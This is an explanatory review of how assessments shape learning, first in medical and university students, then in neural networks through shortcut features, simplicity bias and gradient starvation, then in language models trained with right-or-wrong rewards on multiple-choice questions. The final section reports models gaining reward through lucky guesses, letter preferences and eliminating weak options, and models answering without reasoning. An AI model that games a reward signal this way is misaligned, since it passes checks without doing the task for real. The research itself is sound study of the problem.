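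Cilliers, Schuwirth and van der Vleuten (2012), in *A model of the pre-assessment learning effects of assessment is operational*, describe how students weigh up such considerations. From long interviews with 18 South African medical students, they concluded that students preparing for an assessment consider:

- how likely it is to affect them, and how much
- whether a given way of studying would get the result they want, and what it would cost them
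- whether they feel capable of it
- what teachers and other students would think

Senior doctors questioned these students almost daily on ward rounds. The students studied more regularly than they did for exams, mainly to avoid humiliation. One described a consultant who asked "the most impossible, weirdest stuff", so she tried to read everything. Although she could hardly predict the questions, she still crammed, and "as soon as that presentation is finished, everything flies out of your mind". With a kinder consultant, she went on reading about the subject in the evening and remembered it. One student's account is limited evidence, but it suggests that unpredictable questions aren't enough to induce a deep approach when students are afraid.

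### Why closed books led to deeper study

Open-book exams reduce the need to memorize, but they don't necessarily lead students to study more deeply. In *Influence of open- and closed-book tests on medical students' learning approaches*, Heijne-Penninga, Kuks and colleagues (2008) asked 423 second-year and 306 third-year medical students how they had prepared for each kind of test. In both years, students reported deeper study for the closed-book test, although the researchers had expected the open-book test to encourage it.

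In *Open-book tests assessed*, Heijne-Penninga (2010) reports that 239 second-year students averaged 79.4 for closed-book preparation and 77.5 for open-book preparation on a scale from 24 to 120, a gap of less than a fifth of a standard deviation. The difference in time was much larger, at 20.1 hours a week for closed-book preparation and 11.2 for open-book.

Heijne-Penninga and colleagues offer three explanations: students need to study deeply to remember the material, they feel more confident when preparing for closed-book tests, and they are more motivated to study for them. The first fits Marton and Säljö's report that school students in Hong Kong appeared to work out what material meant before memorizing it. Memorizing and understanding can go together, and an exam that requires students to remember a lot may give them a reason to look for structure in the material.

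However, the two parts of the exam tested different material, which weakens the comparison. At Groningen, where Heijne-Penninga did this research, the closed-book questions covered core knowledge that every doctor should be able to recall, and the open-book questions covered material that doctors can look up. Students may have worked harder on the core material because it mattered more. Both parts were also multiple choice, and a multiple-choice test is a narrow version of an open-book exam. Neither deep study nor preparation time predicted scores on either part once Heijne-Penninga controlled for the other factors.

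In *Open-Book Versus Closed-Book Tests in University Classes*, Rummer, Schweppe and Schwede (2019) measured learning rather than asking students about it. In two parallel psychology courses, students answered two or three questions in each of seven lessons, either with or without their notes. The group without notes did better on a surprise test in the eighth week and on questions about the same lessons in the final exam six weeks later. The testing effect could explain this without any change in how students studied, but the result also fits Agarwal and Roediger's finding about students who expect an open-book test.

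An open-book exam may therefore have the same effect as Säljö's summaries. It is meant to free students to think, but it also gives them an easier way to get through it, because they can plan to look things up.

### Whole courses and whole degrees

Experiments with a single text last an hour or two, and a deep approach might take longer to develop. Many researchers have assumed that it grows over the course of a degree. Asikainen and Gijbels (2017) checked this in *Do students develop towards more deep approaches to learning during studies?*, using 43 studies that followed the same students over time. They counted the results as follows, with some studies in more than one column because their results were mixed.

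| Approach | Increased | No significant change | Decreased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep | 18 | 18 | 8 |
| Surface | 9 | 20 | 11 |

Asikainen and Gijbels reviewed 43 studies and found no clear evidence that students generally move toward deep approaches. More of the studies found an increase in the deep approach than a decrease, so the counts don't show a general shift toward surface approaches either. All 43 relied on students' self-reports, and 25 measured students only twice. Most also followed students across different courses, each with its own exams, so they provide little evidence about the effect of any particular assessment. Asikainen and Gijbels think that averages hide much of what happens, because students in the same group develop in different directions.

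Problem-based learning is a more direct attempt to change how students study. Small groups discuss a realistic problem before they have studied the subject, work out what they need to know, read about it on their own and meet again to discuss what they found. *Deep and surface learning in problem-based learning* (Dolmans et al., 2015) reviewed 21 studies of it. Deep approaches increased in 11, decreased in 4 and did not change in 6. The average effect was small, at 0.11 of a standard deviation, and the difference between the number of increases and decreases was not statistically significant.

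Dolmans and colleagues also report that the method worked better when a whole curriculum adopted it (0.18) than when a single course did (-0.05). This would be an important result, because it would suggest that students change how they study only when everything around them changes. But it depends on how one study is classified. The largest effect in the review, 0.93, came from a five-week computer-supported course. The review's own table lists it as a single course, yet the published averages come out only if it is counted among the whole curricula. With that study in the category where the table lists it, the averages are about 0.10 for whole curricula and 0.11 for single courses, and the contrast disappears. (This treats a minus sign on another study as a misprint, since the table describes its result as an increase.)

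### Predictions for any learner that adapts to its assessment

The research on students suggests six predictions to test on other learners, including AI models. The predictions are about what a learner can do on new tasks, because self-reports are the weakest part of the evidence on students.

1. When a cheap routine can satisfy a task meant to require understanding, training on that task will improve performance on it more than on new tasks that need the same understanding. Equal improvement on both would count against this.
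2. Varying the questions will narrow that gap, as long as the cheap routine fails on some of them. If learners who always face the same questions do just as well on new tasks, Marton and Säljö were wrong to blame predictability.
3. Rewarding reproduction will move more learners toward a surface strategy than rewarding understanding will move toward a deep one. This rests largely on Säljö's 40 students, and shifts of equal size from the same starting point would refute it.
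4. Learners with different histories will respond differently to the same assessment, and those whose old strategy still earns good scores will change least. The prediction fails if a learner's earlier strategy tells us nothing about its later one.
5. Making the deep strategy more costly, for example by allowing less time for the same material, will produce more surface learning even if the assessment stays the same. An experiment that assigned workloads at random and found no such effect would be strong evidence against it.
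6. If a learner has information about an assessment beforehand, changing that information will change its strategy even when the scoring stays the same. This applies to students, and to a language model only when its input describes how its answer will be graded. If such a model answers in the same way whatever the description says, perceived demands are no help in explaining its behaviour.

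## Why do neural networks learn shortcuts, and what makes them learn the general rule?

A student who memorizes for an exam saves time and effort, but a neural network has no effort to save. Its loss is also the same for any rules that give the same outputs on the training data. Gradient descent can still favour a shortcut, and a model with only two weights is enough to show how.

### A model with two weights

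Suppose that a model has to sort examples into two classes, labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$. Each example has a shortcut feature, which always equals $5y$ in training, and a core feature, which always equals $y$. The shortcut might be the background of a photograph and the core feature the shape of the animal. The model multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and predicts the class from the sign of the total. Multiplying that total by $y$ gives the margin $m$, which is positive when the prediction is right and grows with the model's confidence. In logistic regression the loss is

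$$L=\log(1+e^{-m}), \qquad m = 5w_s + w_c$$

where $w_s$ is the shortcut weight and $w_c$ the core weight. With step size $\eta$, each step of gradient descent adds

$$\Delta w_s = 5\eta\,\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}, \qquad \Delta w_c = \eta\,\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}$$

The fraction is the probability that the model still assigns to the wrong answer. It is the same in both formulas, so if both weights start at zero, the shortcut weight is always five times the core weight. The model then multiplies the shortcut weight by 5 again, so the shortcut contributes 25 times as much to the margin as the core feature does. For example, when the core weight is 0.1, the shortcut weight is 0.5, and the core feature adds 0.1 to the margin while the shortcut adds 2.5.

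On test examples where the shortcut points to the wrong class, the margin becomes −2.5 + 0.1 = −2.4, and every prediction is wrong. A model with only a core weight would have been perfectly accurate both in training and on this test.

Longer training can't fix this. Every training example is a multiple of the same pair of numbers, 5 and 1, so every step changes the weights in that proportion. Weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at each step, also leaves the ratio unchanged.

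The result is different if the shortcut points the wrong way in a few training examples, say 5% of them. The first step still raises the shortcut weight 4.5 times as much as the core weight, and after 100 steps of size 0.01 the shortcut contributes about 13 times as much to the margin as the core feature. At that point the model gets those 5% wrong and the rest right. Because it is confidently wrong on the 5%, they have a large effect on the gradient, while the examples it gets right have less and less. Further updates therefore lower the shortcut weight and raise the core weight, and after roughly 2,400 steps the model gets all the examples right.

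If training continues, the shortcut's contribution to the margin settles at $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(0.95/0.05)$, or about 1.47, while the core weight keeps growing. This growth is so slow that the core feature would take more than 500 million steps to supply ten times as much of the margin as the shortcut.

Larger models may never stop relying on the shortcut. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, studied the classifier that this kind of training approaches in the limit, which leaves the widest possible gap between the two classes. In a simple case like the one above, this classifier ignores the shortcut as soon as the training data include some exceptions. They then turned images of handwritten digits into long lists of features that a linear classifier could separate perfectly, and added one feature to imitate a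 background colour. The more often this feature agreed with the label in training, the worse the limiting classifier did when the feature always disagreed.

Nagarajan and colleagues trace the failure to two imbalances that a shortcut creates in the data, one geometric and one statistical. The two-weight model can fit the exceptions only by using the core feature, but a model with thousands of features can also fit them by using details found only in those few images.

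### Simple features come first

The two-weight model learns the shortcut because the shortcut's numbers are bigger. Larger networks can learn a shortcut because it is simpler. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures a feature's simplicity by the number of straight cuts needed to separate the classes with it. A simple feature in the paper's data needs one cut. In a complex feature, the classes alternate in five or seven bands, so separating them takes four or six cuts.

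Researchers trained networks on data in which each feature alone was enough to determine the label. To find out which features the networks used, they shuffled a feature's values among the test examples, which broke its connection to the label. Shuffling the simple feature reduced the networks to guessing. Shuffling all the complex features didn't affect accuracy, even when there were 249 of them and only one simple feature. The networks could learn the complex features, and did so perfectly when the researchers removed the simple one.

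This bias toward simplicity persisted when the simple feature was less accurate. In another experiment, the simple feature could predict at most 95% of the answers correctly, while each complex feature could predict all of them. The networks still used only the simple feature and scored about 95% on new data from the same source. They scored between 98% and 99.9% on the training data, so they must have fitted most of the remaining examples in some other way, probably by memorizing them. After that, the training loss was too small to push the networks much toward a different rule.

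Shah and colleagues found the same thing with images. They joined a handwritten 0 to a photograph of a car for one class, and a handwritten 1 to a photograph of a truck for the other. Four standard image networks relied entirely on the digits, although one reached 95.4% accuracy when only the vehicles distinguished the classes. Neither combining several networks nor training on deliberately altered inputs made the networks use the complex features.

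Later work suggests that this result is less absolute than it looks. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) studied the same images using a method that treats a network's top-ranked components as its most important features, and found that networks generally do learn the vehicles. The two findings may be compatible, because shuffling shows what a network's answers depend on, and a network can contain information that doesn't affect its answers.

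It is also unclear whether networks learn some patterns first because those patterns are simple. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for more research on how networks change during training, reviews evidence that they learn the average difference between classes first, then how features vary together, and more complicated patterns later. Language models also learn early to predict each word from the one before it. But the paper points out that networks may instead learn common patterns first, and that simple patterns may happen to be common. If so, developers could get a network to learn a complicated pattern earlier by making it appear more often in the data.

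### Why learning the shortcut stops further learning

A network that starts with a shortcut could in principle learn the core feature later, but the two-weight model shows why it may learn very little of it. Once the margin reaches 5, the model is 99.3% confident, and each step is less than a seventieth of the size of the first. The core weight is only 0.19 at that point. Without the shortcut, it would have had to reach 5 to give the same confidence.

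*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation and described how frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) gave a more general account. It proved that for two interacting features in a simplified, very wide network, strengthening the stronger feature reduces the trained network's response to the weaker one. The paper illustrates the problem with a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. A network that learns to follow the arrows makes no mistakes on the book, so it has almost no error left from which to learn chess.

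Their remedy is to replace weight decay with a penalty on large outputs, which stops the network from becoming so confident in the shortcut that the gradient disappears. They tested it on Colored MNIST, where the task is to say whether a handwritten digit is below 5. The digit's colour usually indicates the right label during training but the wrong one in the test.

| Training method | Test accuracy |
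|---|---|
| Plain training | 23.7% |
| Penalty on large outputs | 68.4% |
| Plain training on grey images | 73.0% |
| Highest possible, because some labels are wrong | 75% |

The network trained with the penalty still learned colour. When Pezeshki and colleagues removed the digits and left only misleading colours, its accuracy was as low as that of the network trained without the penalty (9.4%). But its predictions from colour were much less confident, so when a digit was present, the digit's shape could outweigh the colour.

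This remedy needs some training examples in which the shortcut is wrong. It would not help the two-weight model when the shortcut is always right, because any loss based on the outputs would still change the weights in the ratio 5 to 1. In Colored MNIST, colour is wrong for 10% to 20% of the training examples. Pezeshki and colleagues also used the test data to adjust their method. They say this benchmark assumes that all methods do so, but the assumption isn't valid in general. A developer who doesn't yet know about a shortcut has no such test data.

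Researchers have begun to apply the idea to language models. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) argues that grammar and common phrases are so frequent in text that training fits them first, leaving too little gradient for the rarer words that the meaning depends on. *Syntax vs. Semantics* (2026) derives a similar result mathematically, but it assumes that the loss is far more sensitive to changes in the parameters that handle syntax than in those that handle meaning, and most of the conclusion follows from that assumption.

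### Predictive features and available features

A feature can be easy to learn because it is large, simple or common. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) groups such properties under the term "availability", meaning how easily a network can extract a feature from its input. The paper distinguishes availability from "predictivity", meaning how reliably the feature indicates the label. An ideal statistical classifier would rely on predictivity alone.

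In the main experiments, the core feature predicted the label correctly 90% of the time. The shortcut was right less often, but its values were up to 64 times larger. Networks relied on the shortcut more than the ideal classifier did, and deeper networks did so more than shallow ones. The effect also appeared in images where the colours of a circle and a square both helped predict the label. A standard image network relied too much on the colour of the larger shape, even when that colour was less reliable.

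Hermann and colleagues found almost no such bias in linear models, although the two-weight model is also linear and does show it. The results differ because the classes in their data overlap, so no weights can fit every example and one set of weights fits best. If a feature becomes five times larger, its best weight becomes five times smaller and the predictions stay the same. In the two-weight model, infinitely many pairs of weights classify every example correctly, and the pair that gradient descent finds depends on the size of the features.

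According to a mathematical proof, a network with one layer of standard nonlinear units is biased toward the more available feature whenever two features are equally predictive. The proof relies on several approximations, but tests on photographs agree with it. In one set of tests, the network had to tell water birds from land birds against backgrounds of water or land. The more often the backgrounds matched the birds in training, the worse the network did on birds in the wrong setting, and its accuracy fell much further than that of the ideal classifier. Making the birds larger, removing parts of the background, or removing the background's colour reduced the network's reliance on this shortcut without any change to the labels.

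Availability and predictivity may be harder to separate in practice. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) measured the availability of a shortcut in trained models and found that it rose as the shortcut became more closely correlated with the label. However, when a task contains several shortcuts, the measure can miss one that the network learns later than the others.

### Colour first, digit shape later

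Two studies from 2026 used coloured digits to examine more closely how features compete. In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) found that a network learned colour quickly at the start of training and that digit shape became dominant only later. Colour accounted for 25.4% of the variation among the images and digit class for 16.6%, which fits the idea that networks learn the most conspicuous feature first.

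They model what happens next as a game. Each training example is a player with two possible strategies: its gradient can mainly strengthen the part of the network that detects colour or the part that detects shape. The payoff is the amount by which the example's loss falls, and strategies with higher payoffs spread. (The examples don't choose anything. The game is a way of describing how their gradients change as the network does.)

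In this model, training produces the colour strategy if every step uses the whole training set, and the shape strategy if each step uses a small random batch. In experiments, smaller batches did reduce the network's reliance on colour. Adding random noise to the images increased that reliance, although the noise carried no information about the labels. Li and colleagues suggest that a network that relies on colour can use the noise to memorize the examples for which colour predicts the wrong label, so the loss falls without the network learning to use shape.

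The theory makes the strong assumption that the network already contains separate parts for colour and shape. Li and colleagues checked this in one small network and found three neurons that responded to the digit class and a different one that responded to colour. They report that accuracy on ordinary test data rose from 97.1% with the whole training set as one batch to 98.1% with batches of 128. This is weak evidence about shortcuts, because colour usually matches the label in such a test.

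Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, looked at the amount of training data instead. They compare learning to compressing a file. The total cost of a rule is the number of bits needed to describe it, plus the extra bits needed to record the labels that it predicts badly:

$$\text{total cost} = \text{cost of the rule} + N \times \text{extra cost per example}$$

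Suppose, with invented numbers, that a colour rule takes 100 bits to describe plus 0.5 bits for each of the $N$ training examples, while a shape rule takes 2,100 bits plus 0.1 bits per example. With 1,000 examples, the colour rule takes fewer bits in total (600 against 2,200). With 10,000 examples, the shape rule takes fewer (3,100 against 5,100). The totals are equal at 5,000 examples.

Marty and colleagues estimated how difficult real rules were from the number of examples a network needed to learn them, and used these estimates to predict when networks would switch. Across their experiments, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. However, the networks switched gradually, while the theory predicts a sudden switch.

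More data did not always help. In a second set-up, each image also had a small pattern at its edge that predicted the label very well, but only for images from the same sources as the training data. Learning many such patterns is demanding, so networks with a moderate amount of data relied on digit shape. With more data, they switched to the patterns, which made them less reliable on images from other sources. Marty and colleagues conclude that limiting the amount of data can sometimes keep a network from learning an unreliable rule. Their theory so far compares only rules that use entirely separate features, but in real tasks the features usually overlap.

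### Giving more weight to the exceptions

If a few training examples contradict the shortcut, an obvious remedy is to give them more weight. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa et al., 2019) describes a method that divides the training data into groups, such as water birds on land and water birds on water, and minimizes the loss on whichever group the model handles worst.

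The method fails on large networks when applied without changes. These networks can fit every training example, so the loss of every group approaches zero and there is no longer a worst group to improve. They then do badly on new examples from the rare groups. When training used strong weight decay or stopped early, the method raised accuracy on the worst group by 10 to 40 percentage points in one language task and two image tasks.

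Stopping early helped here, whereas long training helped in the two-weight model. Memorization probably explains the difference. The two-weight model can't memorize its exceptions, so the error on them remains until the core weight is large enough. A large network can memorize exceptions one by one, and stopping early or restricting the weights limits this memorization.

Pezeshki and colleagues compared this method with their own on the task of telling blond hair from dark in photographs of celebrities. Blond men made up only 0.85% of the training images, so a network could do well by treating signs of gender as signs of hair colour.

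| Training method | Average accuracy | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 94.6% | 40.4% |
| Penalty on large outputs | 91.6% | 83.2% |
| Weighting the worst group | 91.8% | 87.8% |

Both methods more than doubled accuracy on the worst group but lowered average accuracy by about three points, so plain training would look best if judged by the average alone. Weighting the worst group did slightly better than the penalty, but someone must first identify the shortcut and label the groups.

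### Too many tasks to memorize

Another approach is to vary the training tasks so that the shortcut fails more often. The clearest evidence comes from in-context learning, in which a model learns a new task from examples in its input while its parameters stay fixed. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, on small prediction problems. Each problem had a hidden list of eight numbers that set how inputs led to outputs, and the model was given up to 16 noisy examples.

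A model can do well on these problems in two ways. It can memorize the hidden lists used in training and work out which one best fits the examples. Or it can use ridge regression, a general statistical method that estimates any list from the examples. Memorizing gives the lowest possible loss on the training tasks, but only the general method works well on new ones.

Raventós and colleagues varied the number of hidden lists and found a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768. Below it, training on more examples of the same tasks moved the model toward memorizing. Above it, more examples moved the model toward the general method, even though memorizing would still have given a slightly lower training loss. Weight decay lowered the threshold, while larger models had a higher one, presumably because they could store more tasks.

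*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) also found the shift from memorizing to generalizing, in several kinds of task. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) found that the shift persisted when the training tasks resembled each other in systematic ways. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) reproduced it in a model simple enough to analyse mathematically. In that model, training loss always fell, but test loss rose during training if there were few tasks and fell if there were many.

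The range of the training tasks matters as well as their number. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) varied both the number of training tasks and the range of directions they covered. With many tasks from a narrow range, models did well on new tasks from that range and badly on tasks outside it. They began to handle tasks from almost the opposite direction once the training range reached about 120 degrees, and adding layers to the network did not change that figure.

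These results support the prediction that varied questions help a learner only if the shortcut fails on some of them. They also add the condition that the variety must be more than the network can memorize, which can be a lot if the network is large enough. None of the experiments shows how much variety is enough for language models trained on ordinary text, where it is hard to say what counts as one task. The coverage of the data also matters when fine-tuning these models.

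### What longer training does

In the two-weight model, long training eventually led to the core feature. The best-known similar case in neural networks is grokking, in which a network generalizes long after it has fitted its training data. Power and colleagues described grokking in 2022, after training small transformers on half of a table of answers in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as they do on a clock. In one case, the networks learned their half almost perfectly within 1,000 steps, but their accuracy on the other half barely improved until about 100,000 steps and came close to perfect only after nearly a million.

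Weight decay was particularly effective in helping the networks generalize. The usual explanation is that memorizing thousands of separate answers takes larger weights than learning a rule that produces them all. Weight decay keeps shrinking the weights even after the training loss is close to zero, which gradually favours the rule.

Grokking is good evidence that a network can replace memorized answers with a general rule, but it isn't evidence that long training removes shortcuts. The training and test halves of the table follow the same rule, so the test is in-distribution. A shortcut that worked for the whole table would pass the test, and weight decay might even favour that shortcut if it needed smaller weights than the general rule. Pezeshki and colleagues trained a network on points that it could separate using only one of two features, and neither longer training nor weight decay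 made it use the other.

Longer training can also have the opposite effect. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained small transformers to predict the next symbol in sequences where each symbol depended only on the one before it. Each sequence followed one of a fixed set of probability tables. A network could memorize these tables and recognize which one was in use, or it could count what had followed each symbol earlier in the sequence. Counting also works for tables that were absent from training.

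With few tables, the networks memorized. With very many, they learned to count and kept counting. In between, they first learned to count and later switched to memorizing, which lowered the training loss further but made them worse on new tables. Gibson and colleagues found that the lower limit of this middle range depends on which mechanism forms faster, and the upper limit on how many tables the network can store. A developer whose network is in the middle range would do better to stop training early, while one whose network is about to grok would need to wait, and neither can tell which case applies from the training loss alone.

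### How much better are specialized methods?

Methods designed to overcome shortcuts don't always beat careful plain training. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) examined methods that learn from several sources of data and are meant to work on a new one. Earlier comparisons had used different datasets, networks and ways of choosing the final model. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested nine algorithms under the same conditions on seven datasets, and carefully implemented plain training was among the best on every dataset.

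This result is compatible with the large gains on blond men, because the groups in that test were known in advance and all appeared in the training data. The methods that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested had to handle a source that was absent from training, and so changes that nobody had labelled. Their result also doesn't show that plain training avoids shortcuts. Nagarajan and colleagues read it as a sign that researchers may not yet have found a substantial improvement.

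Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also argue that a method is incomplete unless it specifies how to choose the final model. Training usually produces many candidates, with different settings or stopping points, and the one with the best in-distribution score may rely most on the shortcut. Model selection remains a problem. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) notes that even methods designed to train without group labels use them to select the final model.

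Some newer methods try to identify the groups automatically. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) reports that one such method beat plain training on almost every benchmark. It scored slightly higher on a collection of skin images than the method that weights the worst group, although it used no group labels in training. On another benchmark, it scored lower than methods that used group labels to check progress. All these benchmarks contain shortcuts that researchers already knew about, so their scores are weaker evidence of how well the method would handle one that nobody has noticed.

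## Do multiple-choice answers and right-or-wrong scoring teach language models to guess?

A language model that can't solve a multiple-choice question can still guess. If the guess is right, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) gives it the same reward as an answer that came from sound reasoning. If a model solves 40% of its training questions and guesses at random among four options on the rest, it guesses right on a quarter of the remaining 60%. It therefore scores 55%, and about 27% of its rewarded answers are guesses.

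| Options | Score | Share of rewarded answers that are guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70% | 43% |
| 4 | 55% | 27% |
| 10 | 46% | 13% |

On a four-option question that a model can't solve, about two of eight attempts will be right by luck. Those two score 0.75 above the average and the other six score 0.25 below it, so training strengthens the flawed reasoning behind the two lucky answers and weakens the flawed reasoning behind the other six. If the guesses are random, these effects cancel out over many questions (2 × 0.75 = 6 × 0.25).

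Random guessing still does harm because it reduces the advantage of reasoning. Suppose that working through a question gives the right answer 60% of the time and otherwise ends in a guess. On an open question, reasoning earns an average reward of about 0.6, while guessing straight away earns almost nothing. With four options, reasoning averages 0.70 and guessing 0.25. With two, they average 0.80 and 0.50. The advantage of reasoning falls from 0.60 to 0.45 and then to 0.30, so training favours reasoning less strongly.

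An absurd wrong option causes a different problem. Ruling it out works almost every time, so training strengthens elimination consistently and nothing cancels out.

### Two options or ten

Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, varied the number and quality of the options. They took 9,417 ten-option questions from MMLU-Pro, a test that covers many academic subjects, and set aside 1,413 of them for testing. To make versions with two, four, six and eight options, they kept the right answer and chose wrong options at random. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2-7B separately on each version and tested them on all five. They also trained a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, on the two-option and ten-option versions.

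| Model | Options in training | Score with 2 options | Score with 10 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 80.3% | 52.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10 | 77.0% | 58.6% |
| Qwen2-7B | 2 | 77.6% | 46.7% |
| Qwen2-7B | 10 | 68.7% | 50.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | No training | 81.9% | 62.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2 | 86.1% | 62.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 10 | 83.8% | 67.9% |

The number of options in training made little difference to scores averaged over all five test formats. Llama scored between 63% and 66%, and Qwen2 between 57% and 59%. Whether the training format matched the test format mattered more. Middlebrooks and colleagues described a similar pattern in classroom studies.

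The results for the largest model help separate knowledge from test-taking. Two-option training raised its two-option score by 4.3 points. If a model either knows an answer or guesses at random, it must have known about 8.5% more of the answers, since it would already have guessed half of them correctly. Its ten-option score should then have risen by about 7.7 points, but it rose by only 0.3, so most of the gain was specific to the two-option format. The gain from ten-option training carried over better. That training raised the ten-option score by 5.3 points, which should have raised the two-option score by about 3 points, and it rose by 1.9.

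Part of the explanation may be a preference for certain letters. Guo and colleagues rearranged the ten-option test so that each letter was right equally often. After two-option training, both smaller models chose A and B too often, while after ten-option training their choices were close to even. The right answer in two-option training was always A or B, so this shortcut didn't lower the models' scores there, and the two-option score can't reveal the change in strategy.

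Guo and colleagues attribute the mismatch effect to "a fundamental property of LLMs", which is too broad a claim for an experiment on three models, the largest with 14 billion parameters. A simple way to reduce the effect is to train on an equal mix of all five formats. This gave average scores of 66.0% for Llama and 58.8% for Qwen2, almost as good as training on the best single format (66.1% and 59.2%). A developer who doesn't know which format a model will be given can use a mixture.

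### Weak and strong wrong options

Guo and colleagues had a model answer each question eight times and measured the strength of each wrong option by how often the model chose it. They then cut each question down to two options, the right answer and either the weakest, the strongest or a random wrong option. The table gives scores on the ten-option test.

| Wrong options in training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2-7B |
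|---|---|---|
| The weakest | 49.4% | 39.9% |
| One at random | 52.4% | 46.7% |
| The strongest | 53.2% | 47.0% |
| All nine | 58.6% | 50.1% |

Guo and colleagues conclude that even two-option questions can train a model effectively if the wrong option is strong. They have better evidence that weak wrong options do harm. Compared with random options, weak ones lowered scores by 3.1 and 6.8 points, while strong ones raised them by less than a point. The comparison also leaves out the untrained models, so it doesn't show how much the strong two-option questions improved them. Models trained on those questions scored lower than models trained on ten-option ones, partly because the two-option format didn't match the test.

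A formula in the paper helps to explain why quality can matter more than quantity. It gives the probability that flawed reasoning still ends in the right answer:

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{flawed reasoning}) = (1-\lambda)\,s + \frac{\lambda}{n}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the share of flawed attempts that end in a random guess, $n$ is the number of options, and $s$ is the chance that the other flawed attempts lead to the right option. $s$ is high when the wrong options are implausible. As an invented example, if half of the flawed attempts are random guesses, a flawed attempt has a 0.45 probability of ending in the right option when there are ten options and $s = 0.8$. The probability falls to 0.35 with two options if the wrong one is tempting enough to lower $s$ to 0.2.

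Weak options also led the models to write shorter responses, which suggests that they skipped steps of reasoning. With these options, the models soon got many questions right in every attempt, after which the rewards for those questions no longer changed the models.

Guo and colleagues checked how often flawed reasoning earned a reward. DeepSeek-V3.1, a larger model, judged the reasoning in a sample of responses, and people verified its judgments. Going from two options to ten reduced the rate of these lucky rewards from 24.1% to 9.5%. If every lucky answer had been a random guess and flawed reasoning had stayed equally common, the rate would have fallen to about 5%. The higher observed rate is consistent with models ruling out some options.

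### Better options for medical questions

If weak options are the problem, developers can replace them. Guo and colleagues did this for MedQA, a set of four-option medical exam questions. They had a model write new wrong options and kept those that the model being trained sometimes chose. Then, over seven rounds, they tried to replace the weakest remaining option with a stronger one. This took about an hour and a half, compared with 18 to 20 hours for the training.

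An option meant to be tempting but wrong can turn out to be right. The method produced at least one such option for 222 of 5,000 questions, for example "thiamine" where the answer was vitamin B1. A separate check caught these cases and replaced them.

| Training on MedQA | Qwen2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.4% | 48.6% |
| Original questions | 40.9% | 49.5% |
| Three ways of making the questions open | 40.4% to 40.9% | 50.5% to 50.9% |
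| Questions with stronger wrong options | 42.6% | 51.9% |

These are averages over five medical tests. The gains of just over three points reported in the paper's introduction are relative to the untrained models. Compared with training on the original questions, stronger options added 1.7 points for Qwen2 and 2.5 for Llama.

Repeated runs were meant to confirm this advantage, but their average scores for the original questions (39.3% and 48.6%) almost exactly match those of the untrained models, so the runs probably compare the method with no training at all. An experiment on law questions with Qwen2.5-14B found a gain over the original questions, from 68.3% to 71.1%, but the test had only about 100 questions.

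Stronger options reduced lucky rewards from 26.0% to 11.0%, so they made the training signal more accurate. The evidence that they changed the models' strategy is weaker, because most of the tests were also multiple choice. On PubMedQA, which asks for short answers, Qwen2 scored 74.0% after training with stronger options and 72.5% with the original questions. Llama's scores were 77.6% and 77.8%, respectively, and it did slightly better when its training questions were also open-ended.

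### Removing the options, or adding them

According to Guo and colleagues, other developers discarded multiple-choice questions or rewrote them as open ones when training the reasoning models Kimi k1.5 and Seed-Thinking-v1.5, because guessing makes the rewards unreliable. An earlier study, *Med-RLVR*, found that models trained on medical multiple-choice questions began to give answers without reasoning first.

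Removing the options makes lucky guesses rarer, but it doesn't suit every question. "Which of the following is a fruit?" has no single answer without its list. Rewriting a question can also change its meaning, and it discards wrong options that experts wrote to catch common mistakes. In the medical experiment, open questions improved Llama's score by 1.0 to 1.5 points over the original questions but didn't improve Qwen2's, so the benefit seems modest.

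*StructVRM* (2025), by ByteDance's Seed team, trains models on exam problems with text and images. The team describes two ways to rewrite multiple-choice questions: replacing the options with a blank, or turning each option into a separate true-or-false statement. They say such rewriting helps prevent reward hacking. But the reward is the share of parts answered correctly, so random guessing on four true-or-false statements earns 0.5 on average, compared with 0.25 on a four-option question. Guessing does earn full marks less often, 1 time in 16 instead of 1 in 4.

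Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation*, do the reverse and turn open-ended tasks into multiple-choice questions. Creative writing and similar tasks have no right answer for a program to check, so developers usually train models on them with a reward model that predicts which responses people would prefer. Zhang and colleagues took about 20,000 requests, each with two existing responses, one of them already marked as preferred. The model had to pick the preferred response, and a program checked its choice.

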